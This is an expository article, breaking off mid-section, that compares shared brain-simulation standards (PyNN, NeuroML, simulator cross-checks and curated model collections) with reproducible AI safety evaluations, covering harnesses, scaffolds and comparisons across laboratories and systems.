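# Shared Brain Models and Simulator-Independent Interfaces as a Precedent for Shared AI Safety Evaluations

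## How shared brain models compare with shared AI tests

Computational neuroscientists model parts of the brain by writing equations for nerve cells and their connections, solving them by computer, and comparing the results with recordings from living tissue. They keep public collections of these models and write them in common languages, mainly PyNN and NeuroML, so that the same model can run on several programs and anyone can check whether the results agree.

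Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have a similar need. They test their systems for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, often with their own software and settings, so readers may be unable to tell whether two companies' scores come from the same test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI testing as "only beginning to emerge". Neuroscience relies on a common interface, a curated library, a check that different programs agree, and a shared record of how each result was produced. Could the same parts support safety tests that several AI developers run and outsiders can reproduce?

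Comparing shared brain models with shared AI tests requires drawing on both literatures, because neither seems to contain the comparison already. The closest work is *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning*, by Gleeson, Crook and colleagues, which describes a file format for sharing computational models, but not tests, between the software of those fields. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) urges cognitive scientists to borrow in the opposite direction, by adopting machine learning's practice of using standardized tests behind a common interface.

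### Circuit models and simulators

*The scientific case for brain simulations* (Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three things that people conflate in everyday talk of "brain simulation". The model is the set of equations with every parameter specified. The simulator is the general-purpose software that can execute the model, and a simulation is one such execution. Because "model" is also the usual word for a trained AI, *circuit model* will refer to the neuroscientific kind from here on.

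A small circuit model appears in a 2007 review of simulators by Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*. It has 4,000 neurons, of which 80% excite the neurons they connect to and 20% inhibit them. Any neuron connects to any other with a probability of 2%, so each receives input from about 80 others. The voltage *V* across a neuron's membrane follows

$$C_m \frac{dV}{dt} = -g_L (V - E_L) + S(t) + G(t)$$

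where *C_m* is the membrane's capacitance and the term with *g_L* is a leak that pulls the voltage back towards its resting value *E_L*, here −60 millivolts. *G(t)* is the input from other neurons. *S(t)* stands for the spiking mechanism: when the voltage reaches −50 millivolts the neuron emits a spike, and its voltage drops to −60 and stays there for 5 milliseconds. A few more numbers fix the strength of the connections and how fast their effect fades. After 50 milliseconds of random stimulation the network keeps itself going, and all its cells fire irregularly.

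That is a complete circuit model, but it leaves the method of solving the equations to the simulator. NEURON and NEST are two widely used simulators. Many simulators update all the neurons at fixed time steps, which is simple and works for any equations but rounds spike times to the nearest step and can miss a spike that falls between two steps. Others jump from one spike to the next and compute each spike's time exactly, which is practical only for simpler neurons. Brette and colleagues report that a simulator called SPLIT took 386 seconds on a 2 GHz machine to simulate five seconds of activity in a version of this network with more detailed neurons.

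Some sciences don't separate the model from the simulator. Einevoll and colleagues point to atomic physics, where everyone agrees on the equation and its few constants, so a simulator can be built around that one problem. Nobody has such an equation for a brain network, so a simulator has to be able to run all of the many candidate circuits. The separation also saves labour. *Building on models* (Plesser, Davison and colleagues, 2025) discusses a circuit model of the tissue under one square millimetre of sensory cortex, with some 77,000 neurons and about 300 million connections. Its specification takes fewer than 400 lines of Python because the simulator handles the rest. Many models still lack this separation, though. The paper cites a survey in which roughly half the network models in two public collections were written in general-purpose languages such as MATLAB or C.

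### Why neuroscientists wanted more than one simulator

By the mid-2000s, researchers could choose among many free simulators. Brette and colleagues reviewed eight of them and found that they could often handle the same circuits, but code written for one would not run on another. The reviewers called reliance on a single simulator "an undesirable state of affairs". Simulators are complicated software, and one may contain a hidden bug or an unexamined assumption that affects results only in particular circumstances. A researcher who uses only that simulator cannot distinguish such an effect from a property of the circuit. The reviewers therefore wanted every circuit model to run on at least two simulators so that the results could be cross-checked.

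They also explained why hardly anyone did this. Each simulator had its own configuration files or scripting language, and simulators differed subtly in how they implemented supposedly the same idea. Moving a circuit from one to another meant rewriting it, which risked new errors each time. A simulator-independent description would remove most of that work. The reviewers also expected it to bring together research communities that had formed around particular simulators, and to improve the simulators themselves by making bugs easier to spot. As a demonstration, they wrote the small network above and a variant of it once each in an early form of PyNN, and ran both on NEURON and NEST. The distributions of the intervals between spikes were almost indistinguishable, though the outputs were not identical because the two runs used different random numbers to decide which neurons connect.

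FACETS (Fast Analog Computing with Emergent Transient States), a European project that ran from 2005 to 2010, partly funded the review. It combined biological experiments, computer modelling and electronic hardware that imitates neurons to look for new ways to compute. *Heidelberg Physicists coordinate new large scale European Project*, on the European Commission's research portal CORDIS, reports that the project had 10.5 million euros in funding and 13 research groups. According to Plesser and colleagues, its participants realized that they needed a common language to carry circuits reliably from one simulator to another, including the new hardware, and PyNN grew out of that need.

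### Evaluations, harnesses and AI systems

In AI testing, an *evaluation* is a set of tasks with a fixed way of presenting them and scoring the answers. (Many people call this a "benchmark", a word neuroscientists use for a standard circuit like the one above.) A *suite* is a maintained collection of evaluations. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI systems, illustrates scoring with the task of booking a flight for a customer. The AI may write at the end of an attempt that it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

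The *harness* is the software that runs the evaluation. For the flight task, it would pass the customer's request to the AI, provide a mock booking database, log each step, look up the reservation at the end, and add the result to the total. It usually runs each task more than once, because an AI's answers vary from run to run. For example, Anthropic calculates that an AI that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

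The *AI system* being tested is the trained AI together with the instructions, tools and filters around it. In the example, it could be a Claude model with the airline's rules as its instructions and permission to search and change bookings. An AI that acts in steps like this also needs a *scaffold*, a program that passes its commands to the tools and returns the results. According to Anthropic's guide, a test of such an agent measures the scaffold and the trained AI together. A laboratory that supplies its own scaffold therefore supplies part of what it is measuring, which makes the division less clean than in neuroscience, where a simulator should contribute nothing to the circuit it runs.

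### Repeatable, reproducible, verified and valid

The words for agreement between results cause trouble in every field that uses them. Plesser (2018), in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, traces the confusion. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout, an early advocate of careful computing, used "reproducing" for running the same software on the same data, a job he thought a clerk could do. Analytical chemists had long used the word for something harder. If one student measures the same solution five times in quick succession with the same glassware, the spread of the results shows the repeatability of the method. If five people in five laboratories do it, each with their own glassware, the spread shows its reproducibility. The two are connected:

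$$s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2$$

Here *s_r* is the spread within one laboratory, *s_L* the spread that comes from differences between laboratories, and *s_R* the total.

The definitions of *repeatable* and *reproducible* that suit this subject are close to the chemists' and come from systems biology, a neighbouring field that simulates the chemistry of cells. They follow *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* (Smith, Malik-Sheriff and colleagues, 2025). A result is *repeatable* if the same software and settings produce it again. It is *reproducible* if other people, or other software, get a compatible result by carrying out the described procedure. The paper treats repeatability as much the weaker sign of soundness, because an unknown error in the software will recur every time.

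*Verification* is checking that software computes what its description says. Smith and colleagues do it by running one simulation experiment on several simulators and checking that the results match. *Validation* is checking that a circuit model, or a test score, corresponds to what it is meant to represent in the world. Two simulators can produce identical results for a circuit that resembles no animal's brain. An AI test can also pass verification but fail validation. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a public evaluation because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. The harness would pass verification because it scored the attempt as the evaluation prescribed, but the score was wrong as a measure of how well the AI serves a customer.

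AI testers have not settled on these meanings. In August 2026 NIST was still asking for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification for AI.

### Two ways to draw the comparison

*Challenges in Reproducibility, Replicability, and Comparability of Computational Models and Tools*, a paper on computational neuroscience, uses "comparability" to mean either comparing one circuit model's results across several tools or comparing the results of different circuit models. AI testing has counterparts to both, and nearly everything one can infer from a match between two scores depends on which kind of comparison was made.

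In a *comparison of laboratories*, the evaluation corresponds to the circuit model, and each laboratory's test set-up (its harness, settings and connection to the AI system) corresponds to the simulator. All the laboratories test the same AI system, and their results should agree. Unlike the text of a circuit model, which contains everything a simulator needs, the text of an evaluation does not contain the AI system, so the laboratories must also make sure they are testing the same one. That is harder when the system is proprietary and outsiders can reach it only on its developer's terms.

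In a *comparison of AI systems*, the AI system takes the simulator's place. One laboratory runs the same evaluation on many systems, each with an *adapter*, code that translates the common interface into that system's own commands. The software works like PyNN, which sends one script to many simulators. The purpose is closer to comparing different circuit models, because testers expect the results to differ and want to measure the difference. The image-recognition contests that *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* holds up as an example worked this way. ImageNet, a shared set of pictures, was valuable because a neural network called AlexNet did better on it than its rivals when many researchers doubted neural networks.

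The table shows both comparisons for an imaginary evaluation of 200 flight-booking requests, with invented scores.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Scores | What the near-match indicates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Of laboratories | The evaluation and AI system A | A scores 61% in laboratory 1 and 62% in laboratory 2 | The two set-ups probably both carry out the evaluation as described |
| Of AI systems | The evaluation and laboratory 1's set-up | In laboratory 1, A scores 61% and B scores 62% | If the set-up works, A and B are about equally good at this test |

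The numbers are the same in both rows, but only the match between laboratories is evidence that the scores are correct. Suppose laboratory 1's harness mistakenly reads the AI's closing message instead of checking the database, so every attempt that ends with a confident claim of success passes. A and B may both get inflated scores, and those scores may well be close, so a match between them would not reveal the mistake. Laboratory 2 wrote its own harness, which checks the database. Its score for A would be lower, and someone would investigate the difference.

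Agreement between laboratories is stronger evidence when they work more independently. If both installed the same harness, they share its bugs, and their agreement shows little more than that the result is repeatable. Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, make the general point for neuroscience that the same incorrect method will accurately reproduce an incorrect result. They treat agreement between two implementations as circumstantial evidence and propose the term "substantiation" to distinguish it from validation against experimental data.

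Testers already compare both laboratories and AI systems, sometimes within one project. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for independent testers. The guide warns that an AI can be degraded when testers access it, for instance because of a bug in the software that serves it. It advises them to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy, which amounts to a small-scale comparison between laboratories. For comparisons between AI systems, the guide recommends identical scoring but allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find out the most each system can do, which is called *elicitation*. PyNN has no equivalent, because its users don't rewrite a circuit to get the best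 results from each simulator.

A reader of published scores often faces a third situation, in which company A has tested its own system with its own set-up and company B has done likewise. The two scores then come from different set-ups as well as different systems. The chemists' formula gives a rough idea of how much error this can cause. Suppose both systems have a 61% chance on each of the 200 requests. A single run then has a spread of about 3.4 percentage points from luck alone. If differences between the companies' set-ups add a spread of 5 points, the total for each score is about 6, and the gap between two such scores has a spread of between eight and nine. One company could therefore report a lead of eight points over the other with no difference between the systems.

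## How PyNN and NeuroML run one brain model on many simulators

If a laboratory wants to run 20 circuit models on four simulators and rewrites every circuit for every simulator, its programmers have 80 programs to write and check. With a common language, they need only 20 descriptions and four adapters, one for each simulator. As Davison, Brüderle and colleagues (2009) point out in *PyNN*, programmers then do the translation once per simulator instead of once per circuit.

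PyNN (pronounced "pine") is procedural, meaning that the modeller writes a Python program that builds the circuit step by step. NeuroML is declarative, so the modeller supplies a file listing the circuit's parts and their properties, and other software determines how to build it.

### A neuron to translate

A single leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind that makes up Brette and colleagues' small network, is enough to show both at work. Take one with a membrane time constant *τ* of 10 milliseconds and a resistance *R* of 40 megaohms (MΩ). Until it fires, its voltage *V* follows

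$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - E_L) + R I$$

where *E_L* is the resting voltage and *I* is a current that the experimenter injects. The time constant sets how quickly the voltage settles after a change, and the resistance sets how far a given current moves it.

Some software takes the neuron's capacitance *C* and leak conductance *g_L* instead. Dividing the equation by *R* gives that version:

$$C \frac{dV}{dt} = -g_L (V - E_L) + I$$

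$$g_L = \frac{1}{R} = \frac{1}{40\ \text{M}\Omega} = 25\ \text{nS}, \qquad C = \frac{\tau}{R} = \frac{10\ \text{ms}}{40\ \text{M}\Omega} = 250\ \text{pF}$$

Both forms describe the same neuron. In this example, it rests at −65 millivolts, fires at −50 and returns to −65, which are the default values in PyNN's *Standard models*. It has no recovery period after a spike. A steady current of 0.5 nanoamps pushes the voltage towards −45 (20 millivolts above rest, because *RI* = 20 mV). The voltage crosses the threshold after *τ* ln(20/5), or about 13.86 milliseconds, and the cycle starts again, so any correct translation should produce about 72 spikes a second.

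### How PyNN builds a circuit

In PyNN the whole experiment fits in a few lines:

```python
import pyNN.nest as sim

sim.setup(timestep=0.1)
cell = sim.Population(1, sim.IF_curr_alpha(
    cm=0.25, tau_m=10.0, v_rest=-65.0,
    v_reset=-65.0, v_thresh=-50.0, i_offset=0.5))
cell.record("spikes")
sim.run(1000.0)
```

The first line selects NEST. To use NEURON, the modeller changes it to `import pyNN.neuron as sim` and leaves the rest unchanged. `IF_curr_alpha` is one of PyNN's standard neuron types, an integrate-and-fire neuron whose synapses deliver a current pulse with a particular shape.

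A `Population` is a group of neurons of one type, though the group here has only one neuron. The modeller joins populations into a network with `Projections`, each with a rule for which neurons connect, such as the 2% chance of connection in Brette and colleagues' network. Davison and colleagues build a similar network of 5,000 neurons from two populations, one excitatory and one inhibitory, and four projections, connecting each population to itself and to the other. PyNN also has lower-level commands that create and connect neurons one at a time. Davison and colleagues admit that maintaining both sets of commands is a burden, but most older simulation programs work neuron by neuron, and the lower-level commands make them easier to convert.

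When the script creates a neuron, the adapter for the chosen simulator translates the neuron's type and parameters. The table describes the example neuron using the names and units that Davison and colleagues list. PCSIM is another simulator PyNN supported at the time.

| Quantity | PyNN | NEST | NEURON | PCSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capacitance | `cm` = 0.25 nF | `C_m` = 250 pF | `CM` = 0.25 nF | `Cm` = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ F |
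| Time constant | `tau_m` = 10 ms | `tau_m` = 10 ms | `tau_m` = 10 ms | `taum` = 0.01 s |
| Resting voltage | `v_rest` = −65 mV | `E_L` = −65 mV | `v_rest` = −65 mV | `Vresting` = −0.065 V |
| Threshold | `v_thresh` = −50 mV | `V_th` = −50 mV | `v_thresh` = −50 mV | `Vthresh` = −0.05 V |
| Injected current | `i_offset` = 0.5 nA | `I_e` = 500 pA | `i_offset` = 0.5 nA | `Iinject` = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ A |

PyNN's source code translates a parameter for a simulator in one of three ways. It may only rename the parameter, as with NEST's resting voltage. It may also multiply the value by a constant, such as 1,000 to convert nanoamps to picoamps. Or it may compute the value from several other parameters. For a simulator that takes a leak conductance instead of a time constant, for example, an adapter would divide the capacitance (0.25 nF) by the time constant (10 ms) to get 25 nS. Each rule has an inverse,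 so a modeller who asks for a neuron's settings gets them back in PyNN's names and units.

None of this is difficult, but people make mistakes when they do it by hand, sometimes without triggering an error. For example, copying the current into NEST as 0.5 injects half a picoamp, which moves the voltage by only 0.02 millivolts, so the neuron never fires.

An adapter cannot catch a value that is wrong but valid. If the modeller sets the time constant to 10 milliseconds and forgets to set the capacitance, PyNN uses its default of 1 nF. The resistance is then 10 MΩ instead of 40 MΩ, and the same current raises the voltage by only 5 millivolts. The neuron is silent on every simulator, so running the script on a second one would not reveal the mistake.

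PyNN's designers chose to support any feature that at least two simulators provide, because supporting every simulator's features was unfeasible and supporting only the features common to all would have been too restrictive. A script can therefore be valid PyNN and still fail on a particular simulator. When a simulator lacks a standard neuron type, the adapter stops with an error instead of substituting a similar one. Anyone who writes a harness for several AI systems must also choose between stopping and substituting when a system lacks a feature.

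In most cases the simulator's own developers wrote its adapter or worked closely with the people who did. A shared language also suits new hardware, because the makers don't have to invent their own and persuade people to learn it. For example, SpiNNaker, a large computer for simulating networks of spiking neurons, uses PyNN, although its adapter covers only a subset of PyNN 0.9, according to the SpiNNaker user guide.

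### What NeuroML 1 left to human readers

NeuroML began as a way to store and exchange biologically detailed circuits. According to *The NeuroML ecosystem for standardized multi-scale modeling in neuroscience* (Sinha, Gleeson and colleagues, 2025), version 1 could describe a neuron's branching shape, its electrical properties and the network around it. It served as a common format for the simulators NEURON, GENESIS and MOOSE.

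A NeuroML version 1 file gave the type of each component and the values of its parameters, but not the equations for how the component behaves over time. Software could check that a file was structured correctly, but the equations were only in documentation written for people, so the developers of each simulator had to read it and program the behaviour themselves. *libNeuroML and PyLEMS* (Vella, Cannon and colleagues, 2014) points out that documentation can be ambiguous, so two careful programmers may produce different neurons from the same text.

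Even a well-known model's name can mean different things in different simulators. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, published in 1952, explains a neuron's spikes through channels in its membrane that open and close as the voltage changes. In *The Layer-Oriented Approach to Declarative Languages for Biological Modeling*, Raikov and De Schutter (2012) compare what the simulators GENESIS and NEURON provide under that name. In GENESIS, the user can choose the formulas for how fast the channels open and close, so the object covers a family of neurons, while in NEURON's equivalent the formulas are fixed and the user can change only the numbers in them.

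Prose descriptions of a model can also be wrong. A tutorial for another modelling tool, TVBO's *Ex0*, shows an integrate-and-fire neuron with a resting voltage of −50 millivolts, a threshold of −55 and a reset value of −70. The tutorial wrongly says that the neuron will never fire because its resting voltage is above its threshold. The neuron fires repeatedly for that very reason, since after each reset the voltage climbs from −70 towards −50 and crosses −55 on the way, about every 42 milliseconds. The tutorial's equation is correct, so software that reads it gets the right behaviour, but a programmer who relied on the prose would not.

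Version 1 was also hard to extend. Sinha and colleagues note that adding any new kind of component meant changing the standard and then every simulator that supported it.

### How LEMS puts the equations into the standard

NeuroML 2, which came out in 2014, solved this by building on a second language, LEMS (Low Entropy Model Specification). LEMS separates a *ComponentType*, the general definition of a kind of thing, from a *Component*, one instance with its numbers filled in. The type lists the parameters and their dimensions, the quantities that change over time, the equations that govern them, and events such as firing when the voltage passes a threshold. Most modellers never need to open these definitions. They write only the component, which for the example neuron and its current looks like this:

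```xml
<iafCell id="example" C="250 pF" leakConductance="25 nS"
         leakReversal="-65 mV" thresh="-50 mV" reset="-65 mV"/>
<pulseGenerator id="drive" delay="0 ms" duration="1000 ms"
                amplitude="0.5 nA"/>
```

A few more lines place the neuron in a network and attach the current to it. NeuroML also has an `iafTauCell` type, which takes a time constant instead of a capacitance and a conductance. Its equation has no term for an injected current, so `iafCell` is the right choice here.

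In PyNN the capacitance was 0.25, and the user had to know that PyNN measures capacitance in nanofarads. A NeuroML file includes the unit, so the modeller could also write 0.25 nF, and the software would convert either value to the simulator's unit. NeuroML also supports PyNN's own neuron types, such as `IF_curr_alpha`, whose parameters are plain numbers. NeuroML's definition of this type restores the missing units by multiplying or dividing by constants worth one millivolt, one millisecond and one nanofarad.

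Units make it possible to catch some errors before running a simulation. The first check compares the file with a formal list of permitted parts and values, and rejects a threshold of "0.5 s" because a voltage has to end in V or mV. Further checks look for errors such as a connection to a neuron that doesn't exist. LEMS then checks that the equations are dimensionally consistent, so an equation that added a conductance to a current would fail. These checks would not catch the wrong capacitance from the PyNN example, because it has the right unit and an acceptable value.

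Because the equations are now in a form that software can read, programs can translate them as well as check them. Sinha and colleagues describe five routes from a NeuroML file to a result:

- NeuroML's own reference simulators can run it.
- Some independent simulators, such as EDEN, read NeuroML directly.
- Other simulators import the file and convert it to their internal format.
- NeuroML's tools can generate a program in a simulator's own language, as they do for NEURON.
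- The tools can export to another standard format, which opens up the software that supports it.

Other programs can also read a declarative file without running a simulation, for example to draw the neuron's branches or chart which populations connect. That is harder with a PyNN script, because the circuit exists only once the script has run. But a script is better at expressing rules. Vella and colleagues give the example of a channel that occurs only on branches beyond the second fork from the cell body. A short program can find those branches, whereas NeuroML had no built-in way to define such a region. NeuroML's developers therefore now recommend writing circuits in Python and letting the software produce the file.

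In 2014, Vella and colleagues noted that LEMS did not yet fully define neurons with many compartments, the segments into which modellers divide a branching cell. NeuroML's reference page *Cells*, generated in June 2024, still said that LEMS had no description of the dynamics of channels whose density varies over the cell. The reference simulators also cannot run cells with several compartments. The behaviour of some of the most detailed neurons therefore still depends partly on how each simulator's developers have implemented it.

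Modellers can convert circuits within PyNN's scope between PyNN and NeuroML in either direction, so they don't have to commit permanently to one format. A third format, SONATA, stores large networks efficiently. *The SONATA data format for efficient description of large-scale network models* reports that PyNN can convert a circuit to or from NeuroML or SONATA with a single function call. In the paper's example, PyNN loaded a SONATA file, ran the model on NEST and saved the output in SONATA format.

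### Why the same description can give different spikes

Only PyNN's standard neuron types are meant to be portable. PyNN's *Neuron models* describes them as standardized to give the same results on different simulators "within certain limits of numerical accuracy".

With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, a simulator calculates how far the voltage moves in each step. This neuron's equation has an exact solution, in which the remaining distance to −45 millivolts is multiplied by *e*^(−0.01), about 0.99005, in every step. Forward Euler, a common approximation, uses the slope at the start of the step and multiplies the distance by 0.99. Backward Euler uses the slope at the end and multiplies it by 1/1.01, or about 0.99010. The neuron fires once the distance has shrunk from 20 millivolts to 5, which takes 139 steps with the exact solution, 138 with forward Euler and 140 with backward Euler. The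 first spike therefore comes at 13.9, 13.8 or 14.0 milliseconds, respectively.

These gaps add up, so by the 71st spike, just before the end of the first second, the two Euler versions are 14.2 milliseconds apart, more than the interval between spikes. With a step ten times smaller, the first spike comes at 13.86 or 13.87 milliseconds under all three methods. Real simulators also differ in method. *NESTML* (Plotnikov, Rumpe and colleagues, 2016) reports that NEST uses the exact solution for neurons of this kind, while EDEN's general-purpose code uses backward Euler. Neither the PyNN script nor the NeuroML description of the neuron specifies the method.

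The order of events within a step can also change the result, even when both simulators have the right equation and parameters. Suppose the neuron's voltage has just reached −49.9 millivolts, and in the same step a spike arrives from an inhibitory neuron that lowers the voltage by half a millivolt. A simulator that checks the threshold first will register a spike and reset the voltage to −65. One that applies the input first gets −50.4 and no spike, and the neuron fires about 0.8 milliseconds later, or not at all if more inhibition arrives in the meantime.

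Panagiotou, Miedema and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling model descriptions from execution*, use this problem to argue that many simulators tie a circuit too closely to the program that runs it. In Brian 2, their example, the order in which events are handled is part of the simulator and does not appear in the circuit's description. Brian 2 can also run a circuit through GeNN, software for simulations on graphics processors, which handles events in a different order. They argue that the same Brian 2 description can therefore produce inconsistent results in all but simple circuits, and the user cannot tell from the description which result is right. They propose their own simulator, EDEN, as a remedy. It takes circuits described in NeuroML and leaves the details of running them to each underlying program.

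The diagnosis seems right, but the remedy is incomplete. A NeuroML file doesn't depend on one simulator's conventions, and its LEMS definitions specify what a neuron does when it crosses its threshold. But many events coincide only because a simulator divides time into steps, so each program that runs the file still needs a rule for ordering them. To tell an error from a difference in convention, someone else would need a record of the simulation that includes this rule, the numerical method and the time step.

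Random numbers are easier to control, because PyNN can draw them itself, from a generator that doesn't belong to any simulator, and give every simulator the same connections and starting voltages. Davison and colleagues wanted this because random differences could hide errors in an adapter. They also let users swap the generator, since a poor one can produce patterns that change how the network behaves. The runs still aren't identical. When they gave NEURON and NEST the same 5,000-neuron network with the same starting voltages, the neurons' voltages stayed very close for the first 50 milliseconds and then diverged rapidly, because the network's activity amplified small numerical differences.

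Hardware introduces further differences. SpiNNaker's processors work only with whole-number arithmetic, and its designers accept the occasional loss of a message between neurons as long as it doesn't disrupt the network as a whole. A PyNN script doesn't specify either of these. PyNN also doesn't define how close two sets of results must be to count as the same, so whoever compares them has to decide.

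### Circuits that do not fit the interface

Panagiotou and colleagues note that PyNN covers only point neurons, which have no shape. Its standard neuron types also build in the synapses' effect, with one set of timings for all excitatory inputs and another for all inhibitory ones. Real excitatory synapses often have both receptors whose effect fades within a few milliseconds and receptors that act for far longer, and a neuron type with a single excitatory decay time cannot represent both. The developers of SpineML, another description language, ran into the same restriction. *From Model Specification to Simulation of Biologically Constrained Networks of Spiking Neurons* explains that some SpineML circuits have no PyNN equivalent because PyNN puts the response to a synapse inside the neuron type.

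NeuroML covers much more, but not on every simulator. Sinha and colleagues tabulate what each one supports. For example, NEURON and EDEN run neurons with many compartments, and NEST does not. Some gaps are in the translation rather than the simulator. The table marks NEST as unable to run neurons with ion channels from a NeuroML file, yet PyNN's documentation lists a Hodgkin-Huxley type that works on NEST. Sinha and colleagues caution that simulators may have features that NeuroML's tools don't yet support.

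When PyNN lacks a feature, modellers can mix in code written for one simulator. PyNN's NEURON adapter, for example, accepts neurons with many compartments even though PyNN has no portable way to describe them. The resulting model runs only on NEURON, but Davison and colleagues argue that a program with half its code in PyNN is still easier to move to another simulator than one with none. Mixing code also lets a programmer convert an old model piece by piece and test it after every change, so any shift in behaviour shows up immediately instead of after the whole model has been converted.

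In NeuroML, a modeller who needs a new kind of channel can use LEMS to define it as an extension of the existing channel type, which already specifies that a channel takes in a voltage and produces a conductance. A cell can then use the new channel without any information about its inner workings, and the tools can translate the channel's equations like any others. The addition therefore stays portable, unlike one written in a simulator's native code. This approach works less well for changes that break the format's structure. Sinha and colleagues mention neurons that grow new branches as they learn, and supporting these would require NeuroML's governing bodies to approve and make changes to the language itself.

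Either way, unusual circuits take extra work. *Challenges in Reproducibility, Replicability, and Comparability of Computational Models and Tools* tried both Brian and NEST with PyNN, and found Brian more flexible for quick exploration and non-standard mechanisms. Davison and colleagues recommend rerunning a failed script on a second simulator to see whether the first is at fault, but they concede that the layers PyNN adds between the user and the simulator sometimes obscure where an error came from.

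### The cost in speed and memory

Plotnikov and colleagues report that code from simulator-independent languages is often slower or less accurate than code written by hand for one simulator. The exact solution for an integrate-and-fire neuron shows why. NEST can calculate the shrinkage factor once and then needs only a few multiplications per step. A description that contains just the differential equation doesn't include this shortcut, so a translator that doesn't detect it will use a slower or less accurate general method. Plotnikov and colleagues developed a language called NESTML, whose software analyses each equation and uses the exact solution where there is one. However, they wrote it for NEST alone, so it lacks the portability of PyNN and NeuroML.

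EDEN is meant to keep both by pairing NeuroML with specialised programs and hardware. Panagiotou and colleagues tested it with flexHH, a reconfigurable chip set up to simulate one narrow class of detailed neurons. For large, densely connected networks, the chip ran up to twice as fast as EDEN's general-purpose code on a 16-core workstation processor. For networks of about 2,000 neurons or fewer, or with fewer than about half of all possible connections, the workstation processor was faster because it skips connections that don't exist, while flexHH processes them anyway. Even a small addition to a circuit can prevent EDEN from using the chip for it if the chip doesn't support that addition.

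The general-purpose code wastes time by calculating the current from every synapse separately, because a NeuroML file may give each one different properties. In many networks the synapses are identical, and the simulator could add their inputs together first. The paper predicts that this change would make dense networks of simple neurons run at least ten times faster. Much of the slowdown from using a general description may therefore be avoidable if the software checks which general features a circuit uses.

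Memory was a harder limit in their tests. After reading a NeuroML file, EDEN held up to 400 bytes for each connection, including which segment of which neuron it starts and ends on, even when the simulation needed only 24. As a result, they could not test fully connected networks of more than 5,760 neurons on the general-purpose code, although flexHH can reportedly handle 18,240. At 400 bytes each, the 300 million connections in the patch of cortex that Plesser and colleagues discuss would take up about 120 gigabytes. NeuroML's usual text format is inefficient at that scale, so its developers have added a compact binary version and the ability to export networks to SONATA.

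## How brain-model collections are reviewed, curated and reused

Adapters pass a wrong but valid number on to every simulator, so someone has to check the circuit itself. *Twenty years of ModelDB and beyond* (McDougal, Morse and colleagues, 2017) describes ModelDB's contents as "peer-reviewed foundations" for new work. That phrase could refer to any of four checks, which catch different mistakes.

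Brain-model collections differ mainly in whether anyone rebuilds a model from its paper and compares the output with a published figure. Suppose a paper gives a parameter as 0.01 when the simulation used 0.001, a kind of misprint that curators have found in published work. Journal referees judge whether the question, methods and conclusions make sense, and will probably miss the misprint unless they run the code. NeuroML's format checks would not catch it either. The people who review the NeuroML standard decide what the language can express and don't examine individual models. Only a curator who rebuilds the model and compares its output with the figure is likely to notice the error.

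### Three collections of brain models

In the early 1990s, a graduate student might spend several years building a model and then leave the research group, and nobody else could easily test the model afterward. Journals had too little space for every equation and parameter, and typesetting introduced errors. Researchers at Yale University founded ModelDB in 1996 as a place to deposit the code behind published papers. They kept each program in its original language, so they did not have to convert it and could accept code for any simulator. By 2017 the collection covered more than 80 simulators and programming languages, and in November 2026 it listed 1,931 models.

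Under the rules in ModelDB's *Frequently asked questions*, an entry can become public only if it has a published paper and a curator has reviewed it. To protect users from malicious software, the staff look briefly through the code, run it and reject anonymous submissions. McDougal and colleagues add that curators try to make sure the code runs on different operating systems and versions of its simulator. The rules do not require anyone to check that the output matches the paper's figures.

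Users can report errors in ModelDB's models, such as a flipped sign. The staff generally don't count a missing ion channel or an unrealistic parameter value as an error, because every model is an approximation. ModelDB therefore offers limited verification and no validation. Its record is stable because a curator must accept any change authors propose to a public entry, and all earlier versions remain available.

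*Open Source Brain* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection whose contributors convert their circuits to NeuroML or PyNN and keep them on GitHub, a public site that records every change to a program. These common formats let the platform draw any circuit's structure and run the circuit in a web browser. Gleeson and colleagues wanted to reduce the errors they often saw in code for such circuits, including mistyped equations, wrong unit conversions, inconsistent temperature corrections and mistakes in copying a neuron's shape.

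Much of the checking on Open Source Brain is automatic. After each change, testing software can rerun the circuit and compare its output, such as spike times, with stored values, allowing a set tolerance. This detects changes in behaviour caused by an edit or a new simulator version, but not errors that were already present when the expected values were stored. The site also hosts contributions that their authors are still converting, so a listing there does not guarantee that a circuit works correctly.

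NeuroML-DB is an archive for finished NeuroML models. Contributors first converted many of them on Open Source Brain. *NeuroML-DB* (Birgiolas, Haynes and colleagues, 2023) counts 1,584 models from 45 publications, but 1,035 of them come from a single paper. The total also includes parts of circuits, such as ion channels and synapses, and only 11 entries are networks. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many research groups have adopted NeuroML.

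The curators of NeuroML-DB add measurements of each cell model. Their software injects the same set of currents into every cell, records the response and calculates 38 properties of its spikes. It also compares the computation each cell needs with that of the Hodgkin-Huxley model. The least demanding cell in the database needs about a twentieth as much, and the most demanding about 27,000 times as much. These measurements help a researcher choose a cell, but they don't show whether the converted cell matches the original. Birgiolas and colleagues rely on Open Source Brain's tests for that.

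### How BioModels curators check a model

Systems biologists have gone further. BioModels, a collection of models mostly of the chemistry of cells, had nearly 1,100 curated entries by May 2025. Staff at the European Bioinformatics Institute near Cambridge do most of the curation, with help from collaborators at the University of Hertfordshire, the California Institute of Technology and elsewhere. Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, describe the procedure:

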